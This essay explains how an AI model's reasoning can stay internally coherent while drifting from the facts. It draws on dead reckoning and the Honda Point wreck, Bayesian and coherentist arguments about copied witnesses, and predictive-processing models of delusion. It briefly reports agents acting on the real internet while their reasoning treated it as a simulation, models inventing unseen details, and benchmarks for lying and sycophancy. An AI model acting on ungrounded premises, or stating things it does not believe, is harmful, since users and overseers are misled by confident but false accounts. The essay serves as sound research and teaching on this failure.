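# When self-consistent reasoning drifts away from reality in AI systems

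## What does it mean for reasoning to be consistent but cut off from reality?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write long stretches of reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Each step of that reasoning can agree with the steps before it while the account as a whole is false, because at some point it stopped depending on the facts. This failure is hard to notice by reading the reasoning. It can be compared to delusion, the clinical term for a kind of fixed false belief. Psychiatry has detailed models of how delusions form, but experiments are needed to test whether those psychiatric models explain anything about machines. Judging whether they do requires some background on how language models write and how evidence ought to change a belief.

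### How a language model produces text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, attaches it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which builds the probability of a whole text from one factor per token. For a text of three tokens it reads:

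P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given", and longer texts continue in the same way. A model's context is everything it can read when it produces the next token, including the instructions, the user's question, any documents and its own output so far. A sentence the model just wrote is therefore part of the input for the next one. Suppose a model writes that a valve is open. That sentence enters the context whether the model read the fact in a maintenance report or guessed. A model may learn to treat its own guesses with caution, but the formula doesn't require this.

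A chain of thought is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates its use with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while one that reasoned first tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean. Models that reason first are called reasoning models. Developers usually make them by training a model on worked examples and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, often on problems whose answers a program can check (Hu, Gu and colleagues, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). If the reward depends only on the final answer, the training does not check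 the reasoning before it.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that writing out its reasoning gives a model extra steps of computation and a lasting record of intermediate results, though the record may be wrong and later computation may ignore it. The record's influence can be measured. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about uncertain questions, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they collected five separate passages of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. Which passage the model had written accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a given case. Reasoning is supposed to change answers, but the facts of the case were the same every time, so this half of the variation cannot have come from the evidence.

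An AI agent is a model connected through software to tools, such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer interface, so that it can plan and act over many rounds. The results of its actions are added to its context, which gives it a chance to learn that it is wrong. But an agent can also act on its mistakes. Some agents have acted on the real internet while their reasoning treated it as a simulation. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning errors, describes how an agent with a memory can save an unsupported claim and later read it back as context.

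### Coherence, grounding and drift

Coherence is the degree to which claims fit together and support one another. The model's answer to the riddle, a sugar cube, was very coherent but wrong. The model explained that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee, that people keep sugar in high cupboards until they crush it, and that the cube stays dry until it goes into the drink. These explanations covered every line of the riddle and did not contradict one another.

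A claim is grounded when it depends on information from outside the reasoning, so that it would change if the facts were different. A grounded claim can still be false if it accurately reports the reading of a faulty instrument, and a lucky guess is true without being grounded. Yu and colleagues make a related distinction between factuality (whether a claim is correct) and source faithfulness (whether the supplied evidence supports it).

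Reasoning drifts when it stays coherent but its claims lose their grounding in reality. The same problem occurs in navigation at sea. A navigator out of sight of land can calculate the ship's position from its last known position, the ordered course, the speed and the time elapsed. *Dead Reckoning*, a chapter of a navigation manual, explains this method and its weakness. Wind, current and steering error push the ship off its computed track, and the calculation cannot reveal this because each entry in the log still follows correctly from the one before. In the manual's example, the starting position is accurate to within half a nautical mile and the errors could add up to two more every hour. The true position could therefore be 2.5 nautical miles from the computed one after an hour, 4.5 after two and, at the same rate, 20.5 after ten. The errors may happen to cancel, but the navigator has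 to plan for the case in which they do not.

The method's most notorious failure in the US Navy came on 8 September 1923, when a squadron of destroyers was heading down the California coast at about 20 knots. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Lieutenant Commander Donald Hunter, who was navigating for the whole column, had his last solid fix at 11:30 in the morning. He then relied on his own calculations, at times assuming 21 knots when the ships were making closer to 19. A radio station on the coast could give bearings, but its equipment could not distinguish between two opposite directions, and that afternoon it had first given Hunter the wrong one. At 20:39 it gave him a bearing that correctly placed him north of the station. Hunter's reckoning had him south of it, so he demanded the opposite bearing and accepted that instead. He ignored another correct bearing at 20:58. Two minutes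 later the flagship turned east into what he took to be the Santa Barbara Channel, and the column followed it onto the rocks at Honda Point, where the Navy lost seven ships and 23 men.

The case is useful because outside information was reaching Hunter the whole time. Once he read a conflicting bearing as its opposite, it fitted his log. He would have concluded that the ship was south of the station whichever of the two figures the station sent, so by the definition above that conclusion was no longer grounded. The Navy Department Library's *Memorandum Concerning the Honda Disaster* (1931) quotes the court of inquiry, which found no fault with the radio bearings, blamed the men who interpreted them, and added, "Dead reckoning alone can never be relied upon." A second squadron made the same trip that day. Its commander trusted the bearings and slowed down to measure the water's depth, which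 delayed him, but his ships arrived safely.

Something similar happens in models that answer questions about video. *When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the chains of thought behind wrong answers were "logically flawless" but relied on details that were not in the video. In one clip, a person picks up what looks like a red hairdryer and puts it on the floor, and there is no sign that anyone plugs it in. The question was why the device might not work. The model wrote that the person had plugged it in and tried to turn it on, and concluded that the person might have unplugged it during the video. That would be a fair inference if those first two events had happened. Most of the tests used small open models, so the study is better evidence that this failure occurs than of how often it occurs in the strongest current systems.

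### Bayes' rule and calibration

Hunter plainly gave the bearings too little weight. Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how evidence should change a belief, makes it possible to say how much weight they deserved. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

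The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Take a navigator who is 80 percent sure that the ship is south of the station. The prior odds are 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4 to 1. A bearing now comes in that is ten times more probable if the ship is north. The likelihood ratio for "south" is therefore 1/10, and the posterior odds are 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. Converting back to a probability gives 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent. One good bearing should have turned a confident belief into a doubtful one. (The numbers are invented; nobody recorded Hunter's odds.)

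Now suppose the navigator thinks the station is equally likely to report either of the two opposite directions, wherever the ship is. The bearing is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Hunter treated the bearings roughly this way, and the station's mistake that afternoon had given him some reason to. The arithmetic is valid in both versions. They differ in how reliable the navigator judges the signal to be, and Bayes' rule does not supply that judgment.

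The rule also gives grounding a more exact meaning. If a model would have written the same sentence whether or not it was true, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and finding it in the context is no reason to become more confident that it is true. Working through a calculation can still show implications of the evidence that a reasoner with limited time may not have seen, but it cannot supply a fact that was missing from the start.

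A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives a hundred answers with 80 percent confidence in each, about eighty should be right. A reasoner that loses contact with the facts can stay calibrated by lowering its confidence, and drift does the most harm when its confidence stays high. The navigation manual advises navigators to show their growing uncertainty by drawing a circle around each computed position and widening it every hour until the next fix.

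### What "belief" means here, and what drift is not

Whether AI models have beliefs is disputed, so here a model's "beliefs" means what it states and acts on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps an observer predict what the system will do. Smolin and Wilder tested whether this works for language models. They gave each model 16 different questions and decisions about each of several hundred cases in medicine, the game Werewolf and social science. For highly capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well, but for weak models it did much worse. The word is therefore useful for prediction, at least for strong models and yes-or-no questions of this kind. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception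 Detector for AIs* cautions that a model's beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals. This use of the word leaves open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

Drift is easy to confuse with other failures, such as making up a single fact or lying. A model that invents a date and stops there has hallucinated, whereas drift involves further reasoning that builds on the invention or protects it. Lying means stating something other than what one believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests for lying by asking a model about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to misstate it. A model whose reasoning has drifted could give the same false answer both times, which would count as inaccuracy rather than lying.

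A chain of thought may also fail to report the real cause of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes testing whether a step matters by replacing it with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant to it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) mentions models that answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, a sign that the stated reasoning doesn't determine the answer. But a false step can cause drift through a chain of thought only if later steps depend on it.

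The word "drift" has other uses in the field. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "context drift" for the slow loss of a user's intent over a conversation, as when a summarizer gradually stops using the tone the user asked for. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), "state drift" means acting on an outdated version of a fact even though the current version is in the context.

Drift also differs from two problems that involve the user. In what researchers call sycophancy, a model agrees with people to please them, so its errors follow the user's opinion, whereas drift can occur in an agent working alone. Users may also develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. Because these beliefs are the user's, explaining them requires evidence about the user's life and health as well as about what the chatbot wrote.

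## Why is agreement among beliefs not proof that they are true?

People usually trust an account more when its parts fit together. If a suspect was at the scene of a robbery, owns the right kind of gun and deposited a large sum the next day, the three findings together are more convincing than any one of them. Philosophers have spent decades working out when this trust is justified, and the answer depends largely on where each claim came from.

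### The isolation objection

Coherentism is the view that people are justified in holding their beliefs because those beliefs fit together. If every belief needs a reason, and that reason is another belief that needs its own, the chain seems never to end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, coherentists respond by rejecting the picture of a chain. They hold that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by contributing to the system. Most modern coherentists think coherence is a sign that a belief is true, not what makes it true.

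The isolation objection is that nobody has explained why coherence, or agreement among beliefs, should be a sign of truth. A person can check coherence by looking only at the beliefs themselves, so a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world. Olsson (2002) notes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. A related objection is that many coherent systems contradict one another, so they cannot all be true. For example, a skilled novelist could rewrite the last chapter of a detective story so that a different character is guilty and every clue still makes sense.

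### Lewis's witnesses

In a 1946 book, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument that agreement still matters. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Their agreement is no surprise if they are telling the truth. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if their story were false, because a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories. Lewis compared this coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

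Lewis held that agreement among witnesses is evidence only if the witnesses are independent and each report has at least a little credibility of its own. Without the independence requirement, agreement among liars who "fudged their stories into agreement" would also count as evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much the first condition matters. Let a claim have a prior probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each witness asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Independence means that, once it is settled whether the claim is true, what one witness says has no bearing on what another will say. The likelihood ratios then multiply:

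1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9 ≈ 7.1

Odds of 7.1 to 1 are a probability of about 0.88. Now let the second and third witnesses repeat whatever the first one said. A copier is certain to agree with the first report whether the claim is true or false, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1:

1/9 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

That is a probability of about 0.31, the same as after the first report alone. The transcripts of the two cases could be identical. Olsson credits the philosopher Alvin Goldman with a Bayesian proof that copying witnesses add nothing, and says that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without destroying it. If each later witness tosses a coin to decide whether to copy or answer independently, for example, each later report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and three agreeing reports raise the probability of the claim to 0.5.

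| Agreeing reports | All independent | Later ones copy half the time | Later ones always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

### BonJour's defence and retreat

Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), agreed with Lewis that the witnesses must be independent, but not that each report needs some initial credibility. He argued that with enough agreement among independent witnesses, the only available explanation would be that they were telling the truth.

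On the usual definitions, coherence among reports can amplify credibility they already have, but it can't create any. A report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of ones gives one. If a claim starts with a probability of 0.1, ten such reports would leave it at 0.1. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for witnesses who all say the same thing, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different things.

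Huemer later decided that his proof had not refuted coherentism, because he no longer accepted its definitions. He redefined a report as worthless by itself if it does not support its claim when the other witness does not back it up. He also loosened the definition of independence, and showed that under the new definitions agreement can raise the probability of a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the standard definitions underlie a great deal of successful work on probability, which is a strong reason to keep them.

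BonJour also answered the isolation objection, with what he called the Observation Requirement. Some beliefs come to people without inference, as when someone looks out of a window and sees that it is raining. He required a justified system to include the belief that a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true. The rest of the system could then be checked against them. In a passage quoted in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013), BonJour wrote that claims about the world should "in principle be capable of being observationally checked".

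Critics found the requirement for input from experience ambiguous. *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992) argues that one reading is compatible with coherentism but does not guarantee this input, while the other guarantees it but gives up coherentism. A novel could satisfy the first reading if its narrator insisted on having seen everything in person, even though the events were invented.

In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) conceded that a coherentist theory can contain "a semblance of empirical input" but cannot guarantee real input. He had once replied that an invented system would stop being coherent as soon as someone believed it, because the observations it described would not occur. He now realized that this reply relied on people's direct awareness of which beliefs they have and how those beliefs arise. A strict coherentist cannot appeal to that awareness, since it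 does not come from coherence. BonJour still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component. Other theories, such as Paul Thagard's, allow the same compromise. Thagard ranks claims by how well they explain one another but gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own.

### When a better story is less probable

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true as a whole. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. The beliefs now fit together much better, but they are all true only if everything the detective believed before is true and the twin also exists. Adding a claim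 that the others do not already imply lowers the probability that the whole set is true.

Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the proof but thought that the probability of particular beliefs mattered more than the probability of the whole set. Learning of the twin, for instance, makes Dunnit's guilt more probable.

Luc Bovens and Olsson found a different weakness in Klein and Warfield's argument, which compared the probabilities of the claims as if nobody had reported them. The detective had evidence for the twin, and that evidence counts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an animal called Tweety. One source reports that Tweety is a bird and a second reports that Tweety cannot fly, two claims that fit together badly. When a third reports that Tweety is a penguin, the conflict disappears.

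Some invented numbers show the effect of the third report. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals: one penguin, one ostrich, 49 birds that fly and 49 flightless animals that are not birds. Before any reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2 percent, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 1 percent. Suppose also that the three reports are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 4. After the first two reports, the probability that both are true, making Tweety a flightless bird, is 7.5 percent. After the third, the probability that all three are true, making Tweety a penguin, is 13.6 percent. The three claims are now more probable than the first two were before the third report, because that report added new evidence.

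The result reverses if no third source mentions a penguin and the listener comes up with the idea to reconcile the other two claims. The three claims fit together as well as before, but the probability that all of them are true is only 3.8 percent, half that of the original pair. Klein and Warfield's argument therefore fails for claims supported by their own evidence, but it holds for explanations that a reasoner invents to keep a story consistent.

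### The impossibility results

Coherence may indicate truth when the sources are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable. Under those conditions, is the more coherent of two sets of reports always more likely to be true?

An answer seems to require a measure of coherence, and philosophers have not agreed on one. One proposal divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is, which gives 1 whenever the claims are identical. Tomoji Shogenji instead divided the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two identical claims with prior probability h, his measure equals 1/h, so agreement on a less likely claim scores higher.

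Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, avoided the choice by proving that four principles cannot all hold:

- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims.
- It applies to sets of claims of any size.
- Any two sets can be ranked by it.
- Greater coherence means greater confidence, other things being equal.

Their proof compares two sets of three claims, here called A and B. Each set has the same prior probability of being entirely true, but they differ in how they are likely to go wrong:

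| Number of false claims | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability, set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Prior probability, set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Write a₀ to a₃ for the four numbers in a row, and x for 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of each report. After a source has reported each claim, the probability that all three are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

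With reports that have a likelihood ratio of 10, set A has a probability of 0.61 and set B has 0.65. With a likelihood ratio of 2, set A has 0.17 and set B has 0.15. The order changes at a likelihood ratio of 5. When the sources are good, the main risk is a single error, which lowers the probability of set A more. Two errors at once become a serious risk when the sources are poor, and that lowers set B more. A coherence measure based only on the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both situations, so if it ranks either set higher, it will be wrong in one of them.

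Bovens and Hartmann thought the third principle was the weakest, since some sets may not be comparable. They also showed that the problem disappears for pairs of claims with the same prior probability of being jointly true. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, pointed out that calling sets A and B equally coherent is another way to avoid the problem.

His own theorem concerns the simplest case, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. An unreliable witness asserts the claim with a probability equal to its prior, h, whether or not it is true. If r is the probability that a witness is reliable, the probability of the claim after both reports is

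(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

When witnesses agree on a claim, its resulting probability depends on both its prior and the witnesses' reliability, r. If r is 0.1, agreement raises a claim with a prior of 0.1 to 0.33 and a claim with a prior of 0.4 to 0.52. If r is 0.5, the first claim rises to 0.93 and the second to 0.89. Agreement on an unlikely claim is more impressive, as Lewis said, but the claim starts from a lower probability, and r determines which effect is larger. Shogenji's measure gives the first case a coherence of 10 and the second 2.5, so it ranks the less probable claim higher when r is 0.1. A measure with the opposite ranking makes the same mistake when r is 0.5. Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes between such cases fails for some value of r. The first measure above avoids this problem only because it gives every case of full agreement a 1, so it cannot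 tell them apart.

These theorems show that a more coherent account is not always more probable. Agreement among independent, partly credible witnesses still raises the probability of what they say, as it did in the example that reached 0.88. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in which higher coherence usually went with higher probability on almost all the established measures. Others argue that the theorems hold the wrong things fixed when they compare sets. That may be the most promising reply, though holding enough fixed would make coherence track truth by definition. A contradiction is also still a good reason to reconsider, even for someone who distrusts coherence. Coherence therefore still seems useful as a fallible guide when the sources are separate, but none of this is a reason to count copies as extra witnesses.

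### Inferences from a single premise

Inferences drawn from a report add no evidence that the report is true, though they can look like additional witnesses. Suppose one person reports seeing a suspect in town on the night of a robbery. An investigator infers that the suspect's alibi is false, that he could have reached the bank, and that he had time to hide the money. The report and the three inferences support one another. But the investigator would have drawn the same inferences from a mistaken report, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1, just like the copied testimony. If the report brought the probability that the suspect was in town to 0.31, it is still 0.31 after the inferences. The whole account cannot be more probable than that, because it includes the claim that he was in town.

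When a language model draws several conclusions from one guess, they may all agree with the guess, but they are not independent evidence for it. Treating them as new evidence is a further error, and it can raise the model's confidence well above what the guess supports.

An investigator can still use inferences to decide where to look for evidence. If the suspect was in town, a hotel may have a record of his stay. A clerk who wrote his name in the register without having heard the first report is a second witness. With a likelihood ratio of 4, that entry would raise the probability of the claim from 0.31 to 0.64. If every hotel in town kept a careful register and none listed him, the claim would become less probable, even if the investigator's inferences all agreed with each other.

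## How do Bayesian and predictive-processing models explain delusions?

People with delusions often keep their beliefs despite strong contrary evidence. An investigator who has built a whole account on one mistaken report can still give it up on much weaker evidence, such as finding that no hotel has a record of the suspect. Psychiatrists and neuroscientists have used models based on Bayes' rule to try to explain this persistence in delusions.

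### What clinicians mean by a delusion

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* and point out that mentally healthy people also often form false beliefs, including suspicious and supernatural ones. A false belief becomes a clinical problem when the person holds on to it regardless of the evidence. Paranoid delusions are the most common kind. Others include delusional jealousy and the Cotard delusion, in which people say that they are dead.

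*Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) reproduces the manual's longer definition, which requires the belief to be false and to rest on incorrect inference, and exempts beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture. Critics have challenged this definition on several grounds. The falsity requirement is awkward, for example, because the partner of someone with delusional jealousy may happen to be unfaithful.

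Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs, because beliefs should respond to evidence and guide action. One woman with the Cotard delusion agreed that dead people do not move or talk, agreed that she did both, and still maintained that she was dead. In another case, a man said that the hospital nurses wanted to poison him, but he ate the food they brought. Bortolotti and Miyazono reply that many ordinary beliefs, such as prejudices, also resist evidence, and that people often fail to act on what they sincerely believe. The models below treat delusions as beliefs.

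### Maher's hypothesis and the second factor

In 1974 Brendan Maher proposed that "a delusion is a hypothesis designed to explain unusual perceptual phenomena". He thought people with delusions were reasoning normally about strange experiences.

The usual test case is the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Most people's bodies react more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but this difference is missing in people with the delusion. A man may recognise his wife's features but feel none of the usual response to her, which would make sense if she were an impostor.

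But some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, lack the same response and never come to believe in impostors. Two-factor theorists, including Max Coltheart, conclude that the strange experience supplies the content of the delusion, and that a separate failure to evaluate beliefs explains why the person accepts the idea or keeps it. They disagree about what this second factor is. Ryan McKay thinks that inferring an impostor from the experience already involves biased reasoning. Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton think that this inference is rational by Bayesian standards and that the failure comes later, when the person does not revise the belief.

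The first step looks less rational if the impostor hypothesis starts with a very low probability. *Delusional Predictions and Explanations* (Parrott, 2019) reports that McKay suggested a prior of 0.00027, or odds of about 1 to 3,700. The missing reaction would then have to be about 3,700 times more probable with an impostor than with the real wife for the two to be equally likely. Since brain damage can also remove the reaction to a real wife, a ratio that high is hard to defend. McKay therefore added a bias toward whichever hypothesis best explains the experience, with less weight given to how plausible it was beforehand.

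### Predictions, errors and precision

Predictive processing is a general theory of the brain that researchers later applied to psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that includes delusions and hallucinations. It descends from Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is unconscious inference, in which the brain must work out the causes of its sensations because it has no direct access to them. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes this process as a hierarchy. Higher levels send predictions to lower levels, which compare them with the incoming signal and send back the mismatch, called the prediction error. The higher levels then adjust their estimates to reduce this error.

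Reading, for example, involves shapes, letters, words and sentences. Someone who expects a certain word can read it correctly even if one letter is smudged, because the word-level prediction fills the gap. If the letter is clear but does not fit, the error passes upward and may change which word the reader perceives, and then how they understand the whole sentence. People can also reduce prediction errors by acting, for instance by moving the page into better light.

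Errors do not all have the same influence. Each signal and each prior has a precision, which is the reliability the brain assigns to it and is formally the inverse of its variance. If both are bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the update is:

new belief = prior mean + [precision of evidence / (precision of evidence + precision of prior)] × (observation − prior mean)

The last bracket is the prediction error, and the fraction before it determines how much the error changes the belief. The precision of the new belief is the sum of the other two precisions.

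Suppose a woman rates how hostile her neighbour is, with 0 meaning not at all. Her prior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 4. The neighbour then makes a curt remark that on its own suggests a hostility of 10. If she gives the remark a precision of 1, her estimate moves 1/5 of the way to 10, reaching 2. If she gives the same remark a precision of 16, her estimate moves 16/20 of the way, reaching 8.

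| Precision of prior | Precision of evidence | New belief | Precision of new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 8 | 1.25 |

The new mean in the last row is also 8, but this time the evidence has its ordinary precision and the woman's background knowledge has lost most of its precision. Only the ratio of the two precisions affects the new mean, so we can't tell from a single jump in someone's beliefs whether they trusted the evidence too much or their background knowledge too little.

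### How a delusion could form

Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith's *Perceiving is believing* (2009) used this framework to explain both hallucinations and delusions. If perceptions and beliefs are both inferences, at different levels of one hierarchy, then a fault in handling prediction errors could disturb both. Errors that lower levels cannot resolve would pass to increasingly abstract levels, until the person's general picture of the world had to change. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) similarly traced a wide range of psychotic symptoms to a single problem, the wrong assignment of precision.

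*Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (Corlett, Honey and Fletcher, 2016) suggests that a person with such a fault might have a compelling sense that something about the world had changed, because error signals would arise when nothing surprising had happened, or would carry too much weight. Coincidences would seem meaningful. Bortolotti and Miyazono give the example of someone who notices the colours of the doors along a street and wonders why they form that pattern. The idea that an unknown organisation is sending a secret message would explain it. Once people adopt such a belief, it directs their attention, and they start to find more events that fit it.

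In what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical account, priors have too little precision, sensory evidence has too much, or both. Some of the support for it comes from tasks in which patients do unusually well. Many visual illusions depend on prior knowledge, and people with psychosis are less prone to them. In another task, a device presses on a volunteer's finger, and the volunteer then tries to press on the same finger with equal force. Healthy people press too hard, apparently because the brain predicts the sensation of their own push and partly cancels it. Corlett and colleagues report that people with schizophrenia match the force more accurately, which suggests that their predictions cancel less of the sensation.

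Supporters of this account see no need for a second factor. Corlett and colleagues argue that poor handling of prediction errors would produce strange experiences at low levels of the hierarchy and poor evaluation of beliefs at high levels. Bortolotti and Miyazono doubt that a single fault can explain why patients with ventromedial damage don't develop the Capgras delusion. Parrott takes a possible answer from the philosopher Andy Clark, which is that these patients and people with the delusion both lack the normal reaction to a familiar face, but only people with the delusion give the resulting error far too much precision. That may be right, but it involves two faults, the missing reaction and the misjudged precision. Predictive processing seems better here at describing the two factors than at replacing them.

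### Why the belief stays

The canonical account has difficulty explaining why delusions persist. Suppose the woman who now rates her neighbour's hostility at 8, with a precision of 20, sees the neighbour do something friendly that suggests a hostility of 0. If she still gives all evidence a precision of 16, her estimate falls to 4.4, so the fault that produced the suspicion also helps to remove it. If she gives the friendly act a precision of only 1, her estimate falls only to 7.6. A model of fixed delusions must therefore explain why contrary evidence loses weight after the belief has formed. *Models of persecutory delusions* (2019) finds the same gap in an older theory, which holds that too much dopamine makes irrelevant events seem important.

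Delusions may persist because the brain learns to discount its prediction errors. It appears to track how variable those errors are as well as how large, and to update less on each one when they stay erratic whatever it predicts. Corlett and colleagues suggest that a person in early psychosis might first revise beliefs too readily and later discount errors in general, which would leave the early beliefs in place.

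Under these models, challenging a delusion can also strengthen it. *Delusions and prediction error* (Corlett and Fletcher, 2015) cites an experiment on fear memories in crabs. Clearly contradicting what the crabs had learned to expect weakened the expectation, but reminding them of it without contradicting it strengthened the memory. Corlett and colleagues tested something similar in people with ketamine, an anaesthetic that can briefly cause psychosis-like experiences. Volunteers learned an association and recalled it a day later, on ketamine or a placebo, with no further reward or punishment. The memory became stronger with ketamine than with the placebo. Arguing about a delusion might strengthen it in the same way, by reminding the person of it, although the researchers call this explanation tentative.

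Sterzer and colleagues instead explain delusions through the brain's hierarchy of beliefs. If low-level priors are weak and sensory input keeps producing prediction errors, the brain may compensate by giving its high-level beliefs more precision. A strong high-level belief can then change how new events appear. The woman in the example might see the neighbour's smile as mockery, so she would never count it as evidence of friendliness.

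Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is connected*, explored another route with computer simulations. In each of 250 rounds, a simulated agent received advice about which of two cards was correct, chose one and learned whether it was right. It also had to infer whether the adviser was trustworthy. The agent could form habits, and each decision to distrust made the next one more likely even if it led to a bad result. The decision also fed into the inference: an agent that had chosen distrust leaned toward concluding that the adviser was untrustworthy. If it regarded the feedback on its choices as unreliable, the habit could outweigh the facts. The agent was then in what mathematicians call an attractor, a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. (A different proposal, circular inference, has the brain count a belief again as if it were new evidence.)

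The researchers called an agent delusional if its false conclusions were frequent, confident and usually followed by another false one. They ran 972 agents in each version of the task:

| Version of the task | Delusional agents |
|---|---|
| Adviser always trustworthy, no emotions | 0% |
| Adviser always trustworthy, with emotions | 1.3% |
| Adviser's trustworthiness changes, no emotions | 1.0% |
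| Adviser's trustworthiness changes, with emotions | 3.2% |

"Emotions" here means that distrust made an agitated state more likely and trust a calm one, and that agents differed in which state they expected. No single setting was both necessary and sufficient for a delusion. When the researchers imitated antipsychotic drugs by lowering agents' confidence in their own actions after ten false conclusions, the last figure fell from 3.2 to 0.5 percent. The simulations show that a reasoner following Bayesian rules can trap itself in this way. They are weaker evidence about patients, because the researchers built into the model the assumption that distrust leads an agent to infer untrustworthiness.

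In all these explanations delusions form gradually, but some delusions arrive suddenly, as a revelation. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* (Harding, Wolpe and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a fast process, amortised inference, to the slow cycle of prediction and correction. Amortised inference goes straight from an input to the conclusion that similar inputs led to before. In the paper's example, people are asked what *x* is if 2*x* = 20, and most immediately answer 10. Zero is also a possible answer, if *x* stands for a missing digit, but people who have taken the question as algebra find that hard to see even when told.

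Normally the slow process corrects a bad first guess. Viewers of a horror film immediately take a bread knife in a drawer as a sign of danger. Someone who has the same thought in a friend's kitchen dismisses it, because they know that friends' kitchens are safe. Harding and colleagues propose that in early psychosis this background knowledge has become too weak to correct the first guess, so the person keeps believing they are in danger. The proposal fits patients' descriptions of sudden certainty better than the earlier models do. But Harding and colleagues have only described it in words, and they say that nobody has yet modelled delusions formally in this way.

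### Auxiliary hypotheses

A belief can also survive contradiction even when a person weighs evidence correctly. Corlett and colleagues describe how a man with the Capgras delusion might react when relatives greet the supposed impostor warmly: "Of course they hug her". He says the relatives are in on it. His belief that she is an impostor predicted their alarm only when combined with the assumption that they would notice an impostor and object. Philosophers of science call such an assumption an auxiliary hypothesis. When the prediction fails, he can reject either the belief or the assumption.

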